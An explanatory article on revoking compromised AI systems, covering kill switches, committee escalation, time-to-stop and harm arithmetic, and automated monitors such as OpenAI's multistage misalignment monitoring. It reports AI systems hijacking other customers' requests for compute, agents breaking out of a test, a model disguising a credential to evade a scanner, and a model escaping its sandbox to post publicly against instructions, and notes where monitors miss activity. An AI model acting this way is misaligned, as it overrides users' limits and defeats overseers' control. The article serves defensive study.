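# Revoking compromised AI systems: automated kill switches and committee-based escalation

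## What it means to revoke an AI system

Revoking an AI system means taking away its ability or permission to act once it is in use. A revocation can cover all or part of the system, and it can be temporary or permanent. A *suspension* is a revocation that the operator intends to lift after examining the case. A *withdrawal* removes a model or product from its users. Revocation is most urgent for *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools, accounts and other software, because an agent that has gone wrong keeps acting until someone or something stops it.

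*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical case that shows how difficult revoking a system can be. A language model with internet access has been on public release for a week. At 1 a.m., a running copy that a user has asked to develop a universal antiviral tries to get more computing power. It breaks into the channel that carries other customers' requests, replaces those requests with pieces of its own problem and reads the answers. About 15 per cent of requests now return unrelated answers, and the share doubles over the next hour. When complaints reach a set limit, most customers are automatically cut off, but a short list of essential users stays connected. The copy keeps hijacking their requests while the security team investigates until 5 a.m. The chief executive and the head of information security are asleep, so the team leader consults the written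 playbook and orders a full shutdown without asking anyone.

The *time to stop* runs from the first harmful action to the last. It covers detection, decision, enforcement and the completion of *in-flight actions*, which the system has already sent or queued when the order arrives. In the scenario, detection and decision take four hours before anyone begins the final shutdown, and they would have taken longer if the team leader had waited for his superiors to wake. The central design question in revocation is how to divide that work between software that reacts at once and people who deliberate.

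### How a system becomes compromised

A system is *compromised* if an attacker has hijacked it, if its credentials have leaked, if it acts outside its instructions, or if it proves dangerous after release. These cases call for different remedies.

An attacker can hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, or by poisoning the memory that the agent keeps between tasks. In either case, restarting the agent may do little if the planted text is still there. A *credential* is a key, password or token that lets an agent use another system, and it works for whoever holds it. If a credential leaks, the agent may still be working properly, and someone has to cancel the credential because switching the agent off won't stop the thief from using it.

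Agents also exceed their instructions with no attacker involved. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents left an internal test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that agents differ from every earlier machine that law has had to stop, because a capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and work around it, whereas a train resists only through momentum.

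Danger after release is a different case because the fault is in the model, and so in every running copy. O'Brien and colleagues trace it to testers missing something before release, or to users making a released model more capable by attaching tools or finding better ways to prompt it. Users can make these improvements quickly compared with the months that developers need to build a base model, and no test before release could fully cover them.

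Revocation is also part of routine operations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists leaked credentials, poisoned memory and detected injections as triggers alongside finished tasks and cancelled workflows. It gives an agent's identity four states (registered, active, suspended and retired), so an agent can be revoked without deleting the records investigators will want.

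### Degrees of revocation

Switching everything off is the last of several options.

| Measure | What changes | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting rates | The operator caps requests, tool calls or users in a given period | Everything, at a slower pace |
| Narrowing permissions | The system loses some tools, data, users or kinds of output | The rest of its work |
| Pausing a session | One conversation or task halts | The agent's other sessions |
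| Disabling one agent | That agent's identity and access stop working | Other agents, including those on the same model |
| Rolling back | Users get an earlier model | The service, with older abilities |
| Withdrawing a model | Nobody can reach the model | The developer's other models |

O'Brien and colleagues list twenty such measures in five groups: user restrictions, limits on access frequency, capability restrictions, use restrictions, and shutdown. They expect developers to combine them according to the threat. A rate limit is useful against harm that grows with volume, such as mass disinformation. It is close to useless against a model that can give someone the design of a pathogen, because a single answer is enough. An output filter does more in that case. Rolling back to an earlier model helps only if that model lacks the fault. In the antiviral scenario, the company refuses to replace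 the withdrawn model with any older one until it has checked the older models for the same behaviour.

Milder measures make it easier for a company to act at all. Withdrawing a model breaks whatever customers have built on it, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries this could lead to deaths. A company with no other option will hesitate to withdraw the model. But a partial measure depends on a correct diagnosis of the problem. In the antiviral case, the exemption for essential users allowed the intrusion to continue. In another of their scenarios, a company facing a wave of attacks on its filters considers keeping its trusted customers connected, but decides against it because the attackers could probably break into those accounts too.

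Disabling a single agent looks like the cleanest form of revocation, and vendors now sell products that do it. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) describes a product that ties each agent's access rights to a responsible owner, so that a customer can reversibly shut down one agent and leave the others working. This description comes from the vendor, and no independent test supports it. Revocation is harder when an agent starts other agents, since each sub-agent may hold its own credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent should invalidate every credential derived from it down the chain, and that the parties should agree in advance on how to narrow the agent's scope when full termination would be too disruptive.

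### Who can pull which lever

Control over a running AI system is usually split among the developer, the firm that deploys it and the user. The developer that hosts a model can slow it, filter it, close accounts or turn it off, because every request passes through servers it controls. The firm that deploys an agent built on that model controls the agent's accounts and permissions inside the firm. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises such firms to inventory their agents, give each workload an identity, and revoke access through their cloud platform's existing controls. The user can generally do little more than close a session or take back access she granted.

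IT Brew notes that when a firm buys business software with an embedded model, it is unclear whether the vendor or the firm's chief information officer has the authority to stop the model. More generally, Perez points out that stopping an activity in one place may leave it running in another. A developer can close an account without cancelling the agent's password to the customer's database, and a firm that cancels the password does not stop the same model from misbehaving elsewhere.

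The state mostly acts by giving orders to one of the others. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to suspend access by any foreign national to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a demonstrated way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers and keep its other models available. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Anthropic went further than the order because it had no way of checking its users' nationality. A developer can cut off a specific group of users only if it has already collected the information needed to identify them.

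The two sides disagreed about whether Fable 5 was compromised. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The dispute was about the evidence needed for a stop, and nobody doubted that Anthropic could carry one out. After the complete withdrawal, access returned in stages. On 1 July, Fable 5 became available worldwide again with narrower permissions and a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Users who try the known bypass now mostly get a weaker model, but Anthropic admitted that more harmless requests are also flagged by mistake.

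National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to search their own systems for model names, aliases and fallback routes that might still point to the disabled models. A firm can depend on a model without knowing it, particularly if its software automatically switches to the newest model version.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

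All of this assumes that the developer still controls access to the model. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of the file and sufficient hardware can run the model. If the developer keeps the file and answers requests through an interface on its own servers, withdrawal is simple in principle, because the developer can refuse those requests. If the developer publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them has a complete working copy. The developer does not receive the requests made to these copies, so it cannot refuse them, and deleting the original file leaves the copies intact. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their framework for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models.

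A developer also loses the ability to stop a model if its weights are stolen. If the developer shares the weights with a business partner, it can still stop the model, but only with the partner's cooperation. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to secure that cooperation by contract beforehand.

Safeguards trained into a model are copied with its file, but a new owner can remove them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing models in use and concludes that fine-tuning (further training on new data) removes the controls inside a model, while controls on the platform around it can persist. Cloud companies may therefore still be able to intervene. Most large deployments run in their data centres, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that they could help identify who is running a harmful model and shut it down, even if its weights are public. A copy on a consumer's own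 computer is beyond their control too.

A downloadable model can also cause trouble for hosted ones. In the scenario about trusted customers, the wave of attacks comes from people using another company's leaked model to find ways through a hosted model's filters. The hosted model's company can withdraw its own product, but it can do nothing about the leaked model that made the withdrawal necessary.

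### The 2023 framework

When O'Brien, Ee and Williams published their paper in September 2023, research on catastrophic AI risk concentrated on checks before release, and very little public work dealt with what a developer should do if those checks failed. They proposed a four-stage process adapted from computer security, where organisations have long had written plans for intrusions.

In *preparation*, the developer identifies the threats it faces, sets thresholds for acting on them, writes a response plan that names who decides, and arranges fallbacks for customers who depend on the service. During *monitoring and analysis*, it collects data on the model in use, separates real incidents from false alarms, and escalates the serious ones. In *execution*, it first contains the damage, for instance by disabling an account, and then tries to fix the underlying fault, which may require changes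 to the model and take much longer. In *recovery and follow-up*, it tests the system, decides whether to restore service, and reviews why nobody foresaw the problem.

Their first recommendation, on which the rest depend, is that developers should keep control of access to their models. They also want standing teams to run the process, contracts that warn customers that a model may be restricted or shut down, and a common approach across the industry. The common approach is meant to address incentives. A company that withdraws its model loses money and customers, perhaps to a less careful rival, and the loss grows as more products come to depend on the model. Hardly any products depended on Microsoft's Tay or Meta's Galactica, two early models that their makers withdrew soon after launch.

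O'Brien and colleagues are less definite about who should give the order. They favour automation where people would be too slow and the threshold is clear. Their example is a filter that blocks the design of a pathogen, since the harm is done as soon as the text arrives. They also want people to be able to act, because nobody can write thresholds for every failure. They cite Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the line halt production, as a way of sharing the power to stop. They leave open how a company should divide authority.

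The framework was untested when it was written, and its only support is analogies with other industries and three hypothetical cases. It also dates from a time when the typical AI product was a model that answered questions through an interface. Although it includes limits on tools and autonomy, most of its measures regulate access to the model, and it gives little guidance on the accounts and keys that an agent holds in other people's systems.

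### What exists now

Much of the necessary technology has since become available. Fifteen of Ansari's twenty mechanisms rely on components that at least one major provider already sells or runs. This figure counts available components and is little guide to how well they work. Ansari's analysis finds that the mechanisms work against users of low or moderate ability, and only if the company running the model cooperates.

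Perez compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none provides for halting a model that is already running. Anthropic was nevertheless able to disable two models in June 2026, so the frameworks lack a rule for when a developer will use this ability. Bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down.

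Security companies have moved quickly on agents, and *kill switch* is now a product name. The phrase ordinarily means a technical way, prepared in advance, to stop a system fast, whoever or whatever operates it. CrowdStrike, a US security company, launched a kill switch in November 2026. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports that the product lets a security team terminate an agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its network access. CrowdStrike (2026) is more modest in the summary of its own announcement, where it promises quick control over access to models and says the product will "lay the foundation" for coordinated containment of agents.

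### Who gives the order, and what carries it out

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that a kill switch is a brake, and "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it." The decision to stop an AI system and the mechanism that stops it are separate parts of the design, and one can be fast while the other is slow.

Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access rights, had an entirely manual kill switch for AI agents, according to its support page in June 2026. Policy violations and odd behaviour did not trigger it. An administrator had to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the server that authorises it. The agent could then obtain no new tokens, but tokens it already held stayed valid until they expired or the administrator revoked them. Okta told customers who wanted a response in near real time to set up their own monitoring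 alerts and keep a written procedure for staff to follow. It listed automatic triggers as a future feature.

A committee that decides to revoke an AI system needs some way to enforce its decision, and a kill switch needs someone or something to trigger it, so treating the two as alternatives is a mistake. A firm with a kill switch could still take all night to stop an agent if the administrator needs a committee's approval to use it.

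An *automated stop* is one that software orders when a set condition is met, with no human decision at that moment. This removes the wait for a decision, but the stop can still come too late. In the antiviral scenario, the automatic limit trips when customers mark 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory. People see only about a tenth of the corrupted answers, since the rest go straight into other software. If the limit counts complaints as a share of all answers, 15 per cent corruption can produce complaints about 1.5 per cent at most, and the limit trips only once corruption reaches 30 per cent, at around three in the morning. The limit would have taken about as long to trip as the analysts then took to reach their conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues probably did not intend their numbers to be used this precisely, but the problem is real, because a trigger responds only to what it measures,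 which here was customer dissatisfaction rather than corruption.

The human route is *escalation*, in which staff pass an alarm to people with more authority until it reaches someone who may order a stop. A *default-stop deadline* combines the two routes. People review the alarm, but the system stops unless they clear it within a fixed time. A similar choice arises when the system that grants an agent its permissions is unavailable. All requests can be refused until it returns (*failing closed*) or let through (*failing open*). Every arrangement that favours stopping will sometimes stop a system over a *false alarm*, one raised by acceptable behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues warn that if this happens often, staff begin to treat each new alert as probably another mistake.

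## How delay turns into harm

The damage that a compromised system does depends on the time to stop, T, which is the sum of four parts:

T = detection + decision + enforcement + in-flight actions

The detection phase lasts until the alarm. The decision phase runs from the alarm to the order to stop, and the enforcement phase runs from that order until it has taken effect everywhere the system can act.

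Operators can easily miss in-flight actions, because their screens may already show that the agent has stopped. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents and found that each had at least one way for an action to take effect after a pause, a cancellation or a time limit. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe how this can happen. An operator cancels a task and gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's token and sees the program exit. But a queue outside the operator's control has already accepted a message from the agent, and a remote worker carries it out. T ends with that remote action, so an organisation that stops measuring at the confirmation will underestimate T.

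### Steady harm

If a system does harm at a constant rate, the total harm H is the hourly harm h multiplied by the time to stop in hours:

H = h × T

The following example uses invented numbers. An agent takes 6 harmful actions an hour, and an alarm goes off after 15 minutes. The agent is fully stopped 35 seconds, 2.5 hours or 18 hours after the alarm. The last column shows a different kind of harm, where the number of compromised accounts starts at one and doubles every hour.

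| Stop complete | Time to stop | Harmful actions at a steady rate | Compromised accounts, doubling hourly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds after the alarm | 15 min 35 s | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 hours after the alarm | 2 h 45 min | 16.5 | 6.7 |
| 18 hours after the alarm | 18 h 15 min | 109.5 | 312,000 |

With the 35-second stop, detection makes up 96 per cent of the time to stop. A faster kill switch would therefore save almost no time, while an alarm after 5 minutes would cut the number of actions from 1.6 to 0.6. With the 18-hour stop, even an instant alarm would prevent only 1.5 of the 109.5 actions. Shortening one part of T helps little when another part is much longer, so an organisation should measure all four parts before it spends money on shortening any of them.

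Six actions an hour is slow for software. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates how many unauthorised requests can be made if a revoked credential keeps working for another 60 seconds. A person making one request a second would make 60, while an agent making 100 a second would make 6,000.

Parakhin proposes limiting the number of actions instead of the time. Each credential works for a fixed number of uses, after which the agent has to request a new one, and the server refuses if someone has revoked the agent's permission. In his simulation of the fast agent, sending the revocation immediately still let 500 actions through, because the message took five time steps to arrive. A credential with a budget of 50 uses let through 50. These results match his formula, as expected, because the simulator applies the same arithmetic. With much slower agents the budget did worse,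 allowing about 32 unauthorised actions on average, compared with about 15 for immediate revocation. Parakhin also concedes that an attacker could use all 50 actions on the most damaging ones, since a budget limits only their number.

### Harm that spreads

A hijacked agent may steal credentials that open further accounts, each of which exposes more. If the number of compromised accounts starts at N0 and doubles in a time d, then after T it is:

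N = N0 × 2^(T/d)

When a compromised system does harm at a steady rate, each hour of delay adds the same amount of harm. But if the number of compromised accounts keeps doubling, each doubling period adds as many accounts as were already compromised when it began.

The formula breaks down when few new targets remain, so the 312,000 in the table is not a forecast. *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 paper by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, used a model from epidemiology to describe worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. In this model, new infections depend on how many machines are already infected and what share are still uninfected. Growth is nearly exponential at first and slows after about half the machines are infected.

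If the organisation in the example has 5,000 accounts, about 4,900 of them are compromised by the time of the 18-hour stop. Stopping at 16 hours instead would save only about 220 accounts, because the damage is nearly complete by then. Stopping at 10 hours instead of 12 would save about 1,500. An organisation with a very slow procedure may therefore speed it up noticeably and see almost no benefit until the stop comes early enough that much of the system is still clean.

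Moore and colleagues fitted their model to Code-Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 computers in fourteen hours in July 2001. In 100 simulated outbreaks of a similar worm, it infected an average of 55 per cent of vulnerable machines within four hours. A defender preparing for 95 of the 100 outbreaks would have to plan for 80 per cent infected by then, because in some outbreaks the worm happened to hit many vulnerable machines early. Moore and colleagues therefore advise against designing for the average case, and conclude that containment has to act automatically within minutes.

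How quickly defenders must act depends partly on what they block. *Reaction times*, from the internet research group CAIDA, gives figures for holding a worm to 10 per cent of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. Defenders have to react in under 25 minutes if they block infected machines one by one, but have almost 3 hours if they filter out the worm's code. A list of infected machines goes out of date as the worm spreads, whereas one filter covers every copy. This suggests that closing compromised AI accounts individually leaves much less time than cutting off something they all depend on, such as a shared tool or server. People would probably be too late with either method, because CAIDA took 24 hours as a reasonable estimate for a wide-scale human response.

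During an outbreak, nobody has the numbers this calculation needs. On 4 August 2026, attackers took over the account of a developer who maintains a popular package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. They released ChainDrop, a worm that steals developers' credentials and uses them to poison more packages. The next day, Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported more than 430 compromised packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported three times as many. A committee meeting that afternoon could not have known N to within a factor of three, and its estimate of d would have been no better.

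### What a slow procedure can still prevent

If harm would have continued at a steady rate for a time L without intervention, a stop prevents a fraction 1 − T/L of it. Suppose the agent in the example would have finished its harmful task after 24 hours. The 35-second stop prevents 99 per cent of the harm, the 2.5-hour stop 89 per cent and the 18-hour stop 24 per cent. If the task would have taken less than 18 hours, the slowest procedure prevents none of the harm, but if the harm would have continued for a month, it prevents 97 per cent. A slow procedure therefore protects reasonably well against slow harms, such as a model giving slightly bad advice for weeks, but very little against fast ones.

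According to CrowdStrike's annual threat report (2026), criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they entered, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In one case, thieves began copying data out within four minutes, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026). These are a vendor's figures about criminal intrusions in general, so they are only a rough guide to hijacked agents. Still, a review that takes 2.5 hours would come far too late to keep the average intruder from moving beyond the first system.

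In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) similarly conclude that occasional oversight does not give regulators suitable tools to monitor agents and intervene when necessary.

Deliberation does this damage only if the system keeps running in the meantime. Moore and colleagues distinguish containment, which blocks a worm's spread, from treatment, which repairs the machines. Writing and testing a repair usually takes days, and during the Code-Red worm outbreak it took sixteen days to remove the vulnerability from most machines. Containment can come first because it requires much less understanding of the worm. A committee could likewise pause an AI system on limited evidence and study the case afterwards. How much evidence it needs depends on how much harm a mistaken pause would do.

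### When to pause before the facts are in

Let p be the probability that the alarm is true, h the hourly harm if it is, and c the hourly cost of a needless stop. An hour of letting the system run has an expected cost of p × h. An hour of pausing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, because the pause was needless only if the alarm was false. Pausing is cheaper when

p × h > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c/(c + h)

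If a needless stop costs $2,000 an hour and a real compromise costs $50,000 (again, invented figures), the threshold for pausing the system is a 3.8 per cent chance of compromise, or 2,000/52,000. The company should therefore pause the system even if it thinks the alarm is probably false.

Now suppose the company puts the probability at 10 per cent and expects a review to take three hours. Pausing the system during the review has an expected cost of 0.9 × $2,000 × 3 = $5,400. Leaving it on has an expected cost of 0.1 × $50,000 × 3 = $15,000. The review takes three hours either way, so the extra $9,600 comes from leaving the system running.

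Courts face the same problem when a plaintiff asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains the other side until the trial ends. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, the American appeals judge Posner (1986) gave the test as a formula. The judge should grant the order if the harm of wrongly refusing it, multiplied by the probability that refusal would be wrong, exceeds the harm of wrongly granting it, multiplied by the probability of that mistake. This is the stopping rule above, with h and c as the two harms. Posner counts only irreparable harm, harm that a judgment at the end of the trial could not remedy, and he allows for harm to third parties on either side.

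Both refinements are useful for AI systems. A deleted file with a good backup should add little to h, while a leaked medical record should add a lot. Customers' losses from losing the service count toward c, and the losses of strangers the agent defrauds count toward h.

Doctors use the same rule. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) state that a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with h and H with c gives c/(c + h). *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the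 lung. Pausing one agent that sorts invoices is closer to the malaria case, and withdrawing a model that thousands of firms depend on is closer to the chemotherapy case.

### Restart costs and long reviews

The rule counts only costs that accumulate by the hour. A stop may also have a fixed cost, for example if staff have to repair half-finished transactions before the service can resume. Suppose restarting after a false alarm costs $12,000. After a true alarm the company would have to stop and restart anyway, so only a false alarm adds this cost. The expected cost of pausing rises to 0.9 × ($6,000 + $12,000) = $16,200. Letting the system run, at $15,000, is now cheaper than pausing.

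A fixed restart cost matters most when the review is short. If R is the restart cost and t is the length of the review in hours, c in the threshold becomes c + R/t. For the three-hour review, this raises the threshold from 3.8 to 10.7 per cent, just above the company's estimate of 10. For a ten-minute check, the threshold is about 60 per cent, so a company with high restart costs has good reason to check quickly before pausing the system. It has much less reason to leave the system on during a long investigation, because pausing is cheaper once the review lasts more than about 3.4 hours.

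The result also changes if the harm spreads. If the hourly harm starts at $50,000 and doubles every hour, leaving the system running for three hours has an expected cost of about $50,500, and pausing it is far cheaper even with the restart cost.

The comparison also assumes that reviewers take equally long whether the system is on or off, but they may feel less urgency once it is off. If pausing the system lengthens the review from three hours to ten, the expected cost of the pause is $18,000, excluding any restart cost, and leaving the system on for a three-hour review would have been better. A company that pauses early also needs a time limit for the review.

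### Services on which lives depend

For an AI system that helps dispatch ambulances or monitor patients, an hour without the service (c) can do more harm than an hour of compromise (h). If it does ten times as much, the threshold for shutting the system down is 91 per cent, so the operator should keep it on unless the alarm is almost certainly correct.

Much of that cost comes from having no fallback. A manual procedure, a second system or a partial measure lowers c. Suppose the company in the earlier example can remove one of the agent's tools at a cost of $200 an hour, and that this prevents 80 per cent of the harm. The expected cost over three hours is then $540 for the inconvenience plus $3,000 for the remaining harm. The total of $3,540 is less than the expected cost of either a full pause or no action. Removing a tool prevents 80 per cent of the harm only if the company has chosen the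 right one.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that the parties set notice periods in their contract before any trigger occurs. Notice gives a hospital time to switch to its fallback, but it also adds to T. A contract could reasonably allow notice before shutting a system down fully and none before narrowing its permissions.

### Harm that a stop cannot undo

Some harm is done before anyone can react. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes malware that sends out the keys to a victim's cryptocurrency wallets within seconds of installation, too quickly for any kill switch to stop it. On ordinary machines, the same malware waits 48 to 96 hours before it starts a second, deeper search through password managers and files. Even an 18-hour procedure would be fast enough to prevent the second search if someone had noticed the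 first theft.

When harm takes only seconds, a control has to work before the agent acts. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises oversight checkpoints that take effect after an agent has made a certain number of calls or run for a certain time. By then the agent may already have made the decisions that matter and passed work on to other agents. The commentary favours requiring a person's approval before specified risky actions. The delay then comes before any harm has occurred, but it also slows legitimate work.

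Stopping a system also does not undo what it has already done. Parakhin points out that an agent that has read 50 records still holds their contents after it loses its credential. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats returning from a harmful state to a safe one as a separate problem from detection. Its example is a computer that malware has added to a network of hijacked machines. Closing the malicious program ends the harmful traffic quickly, but a thorough recovery might involve wiping the disk, changing every credential and checking neighbouring computers.

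Revocation can itself cause harm. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes malware that can erase the user's home directory if it loses access to its accounts, though its makers had left this routine switched off. Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, describes a later variant that erases the directory when the victim revokes a stolen token. Cross's report comes from a small news site and needs confirmation. If it is right, a team would have to remove the program that monitors the token before revoking the token, because revoking it immediately would do more harm than a slight delay.

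### When nobody knows p or h

The rule's inputs are less exact than its form suggests. Posner himself wrote that the factors "usually cannot be quantified". *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* attacks his formula as an abomination in theory and practice. A company facing a new kind of failure has no record from which to estimate p, and h may depend on what an attacker decides to do next.

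A rough estimate of the harm can be enough to justify a pause. At a probability of 10 per cent and a cost of $2,000 an hour for a needless stop, pausing is the better choice whenever the hourly harm exceeds $18,000. Staff who can only place the harm between $50,000 and $500,000 an hour can still be confident that it is above that threshold. If their estimates run from $5,000 to $50,000, the threshold falls within the range and someone has to use judgment. In Posner's case, a rough estimate was enough. Nobody had calculated the plaintiff's loss, and estimates of its unsold stock ran from $10 million to almost $30 million, but he was satisfied that the threatened loss was substantial.

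Djulbegovic and colleagues identify a subtler error. The threshold is valid only if the probability of the disease and the harm it does are independent, and they are not when doctors define the disease by the outcome they want to prevent. Their example is a patient who has had a blood clot and may have another. They treat the underlying condition as certain and ask only whether the risk of a new clot justifies the treatment. A leaked password is similar. The company knows about the leak, so p is not in doubt, but it has to estimate the chance that someone will use the password and the damage that would follow.

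They also add a weight for people who value the two kinds of harm differently. A company suffers most of the harm from a needless stop, through lost sales and angry customers, while outsiders may suffer much of the harm from a compromised agent. If the company's managers give their own losses five times the weight, the threshold in the example rises from 3.8 to 16.7 per cent, and they would leave the system running with the probability at 10 per cent.

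## Stops that trigger automatically

Someone has to set the threshold for an automated stop in advance, often without knowing what kind of failure it will have to catch. The software then applies it within seconds at any hour, but if the threshold is wrong, the software repeats the error until somebody notices.

### From signal to notice

OpenAI can automatically stop agents that use Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026. A monitoring system checks whether an agent follows its user's instructions when handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes what happens to a customer's agent.

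The monitor reviews the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misinterpreted its instructions. If it finds a likely problem, it blocks further requests in that conversation, and the customer's program receives an error code instead of an answer. The program should then stop sending actions and not retry. OpenAI also records the category of concern and the affected request's number. Customers who have set up a server to receive notices get one, so that a person can compare what the agent did with what the user wanted. The guide does not give the threshold at which a concern triggers a stop.

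The monitor runs while the agent is acting, so a harmful action may be complete before the block arrives. A field in the record confirms a pause, but this means only that the system registered the block, so the customer still has to check whether the agent stopped. Coverage also depends on how the customer's software connects. If the system can't link a new request to the earlier conversation it continues, it sends alerts without stopping anything. It does not monitor Chat Completions, another of OpenAI's interfaces.

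A monitor also depends on the signals it receives. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. Other signals appear only over time. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts and keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. Anthropic is moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly for this reason. That conflicts with the wishes of customers who want the provider to store nothing. When OpenAI ends such a customer's conversation, it cannot explain in detail what it detected, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*

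### Fixed limits and monitoring models

The simplest trigger is a numerical limit. TechTarget describes circuit breakers that halt an agent when it exceeds a set spending level or request rate. An operator can also block every destination and action not on an approved list. Stanford Law School recommends both kinds of limits because they restrict an agent before its actions build up to the point where a kill switch is needed.

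Fixed limits take little work to set up, and anyone can tell when one will trip. They also cap the loss if every other control fails. If a support agent can issue at most $500 in refunds an hour (an invented figure), a fault that nobody notices for ten hours costs at most $5,000 in refunds. But a limit applies whatever the agent's purpose. A spending cap won't stop an agent from copying a confidential file, and it may stop a large, legitimate job.

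A capable agent may also find a way around a rule. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner detected a credential and blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised the credential. The model wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner, so a monitor reading that reasoning would have found the evasion easy to detect.

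A monitoring model can use context to distinguish a mass deletion that the user requested from one that the agent initiated on its own, which a cap on deletions cannot do. However, it costs much more to run, it sometimes misses harmful behaviour or stops acceptable behaviour, and nobody can predict exactly when it will trigger. Fixed limits therefore suit actions that are never acceptable and losses that an organisation wants to cap, while monitoring models suit behaviour that is harmful only in some contexts.

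### OpenAI's multistage monitoring

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system with several stages. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of the text the model produces). They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use increasing amounts of computing power to examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

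Some invented figures show why a developer would build it this way. Suppose that investigating a session takes as much computing power as running it, so investigating every session would double the computing power needed. If the detectors pass on 95 per cent of harmful sessions and 2 per cent of harmless ones, the investigators read only about one session in fifty. Suppose they confirm 95 per cent of the harmful sessions they receive and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The system then catches 90 per cent of harmful sessions (0.95 × 0.95) and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless ones (0.02 × 0.05). Better investigators could improve on this only slightly, because they never see the sessions that the detectors miss.

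OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company describes this as extra computing for internal research, so a firm that wants to monitor its own customer-facing agents can't assume the same figure.

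The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August raises alerts automatically but relies on staff to stop the activity. Its detectors run continuously, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. According to CrowdStrike's figures, the average criminal intruder has already moved beyond the first compromised system by then. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

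### Pausing the work and asking the user

OpenAI had already built a monitor that could automatically pause the work of an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it was told to post its results only on Slack, which the company uses for messaging. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub.

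After several such incidents, OpenAI suspended access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the entire session instead of single actions. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can review the work and let the session continue.

The user is often the best person to ask for permission to continue, since she knows what she wanted. But she also wants the task finished, and she may care less about harm to strangers. If someone has stolen her account, the monitor's request will go to the thief.

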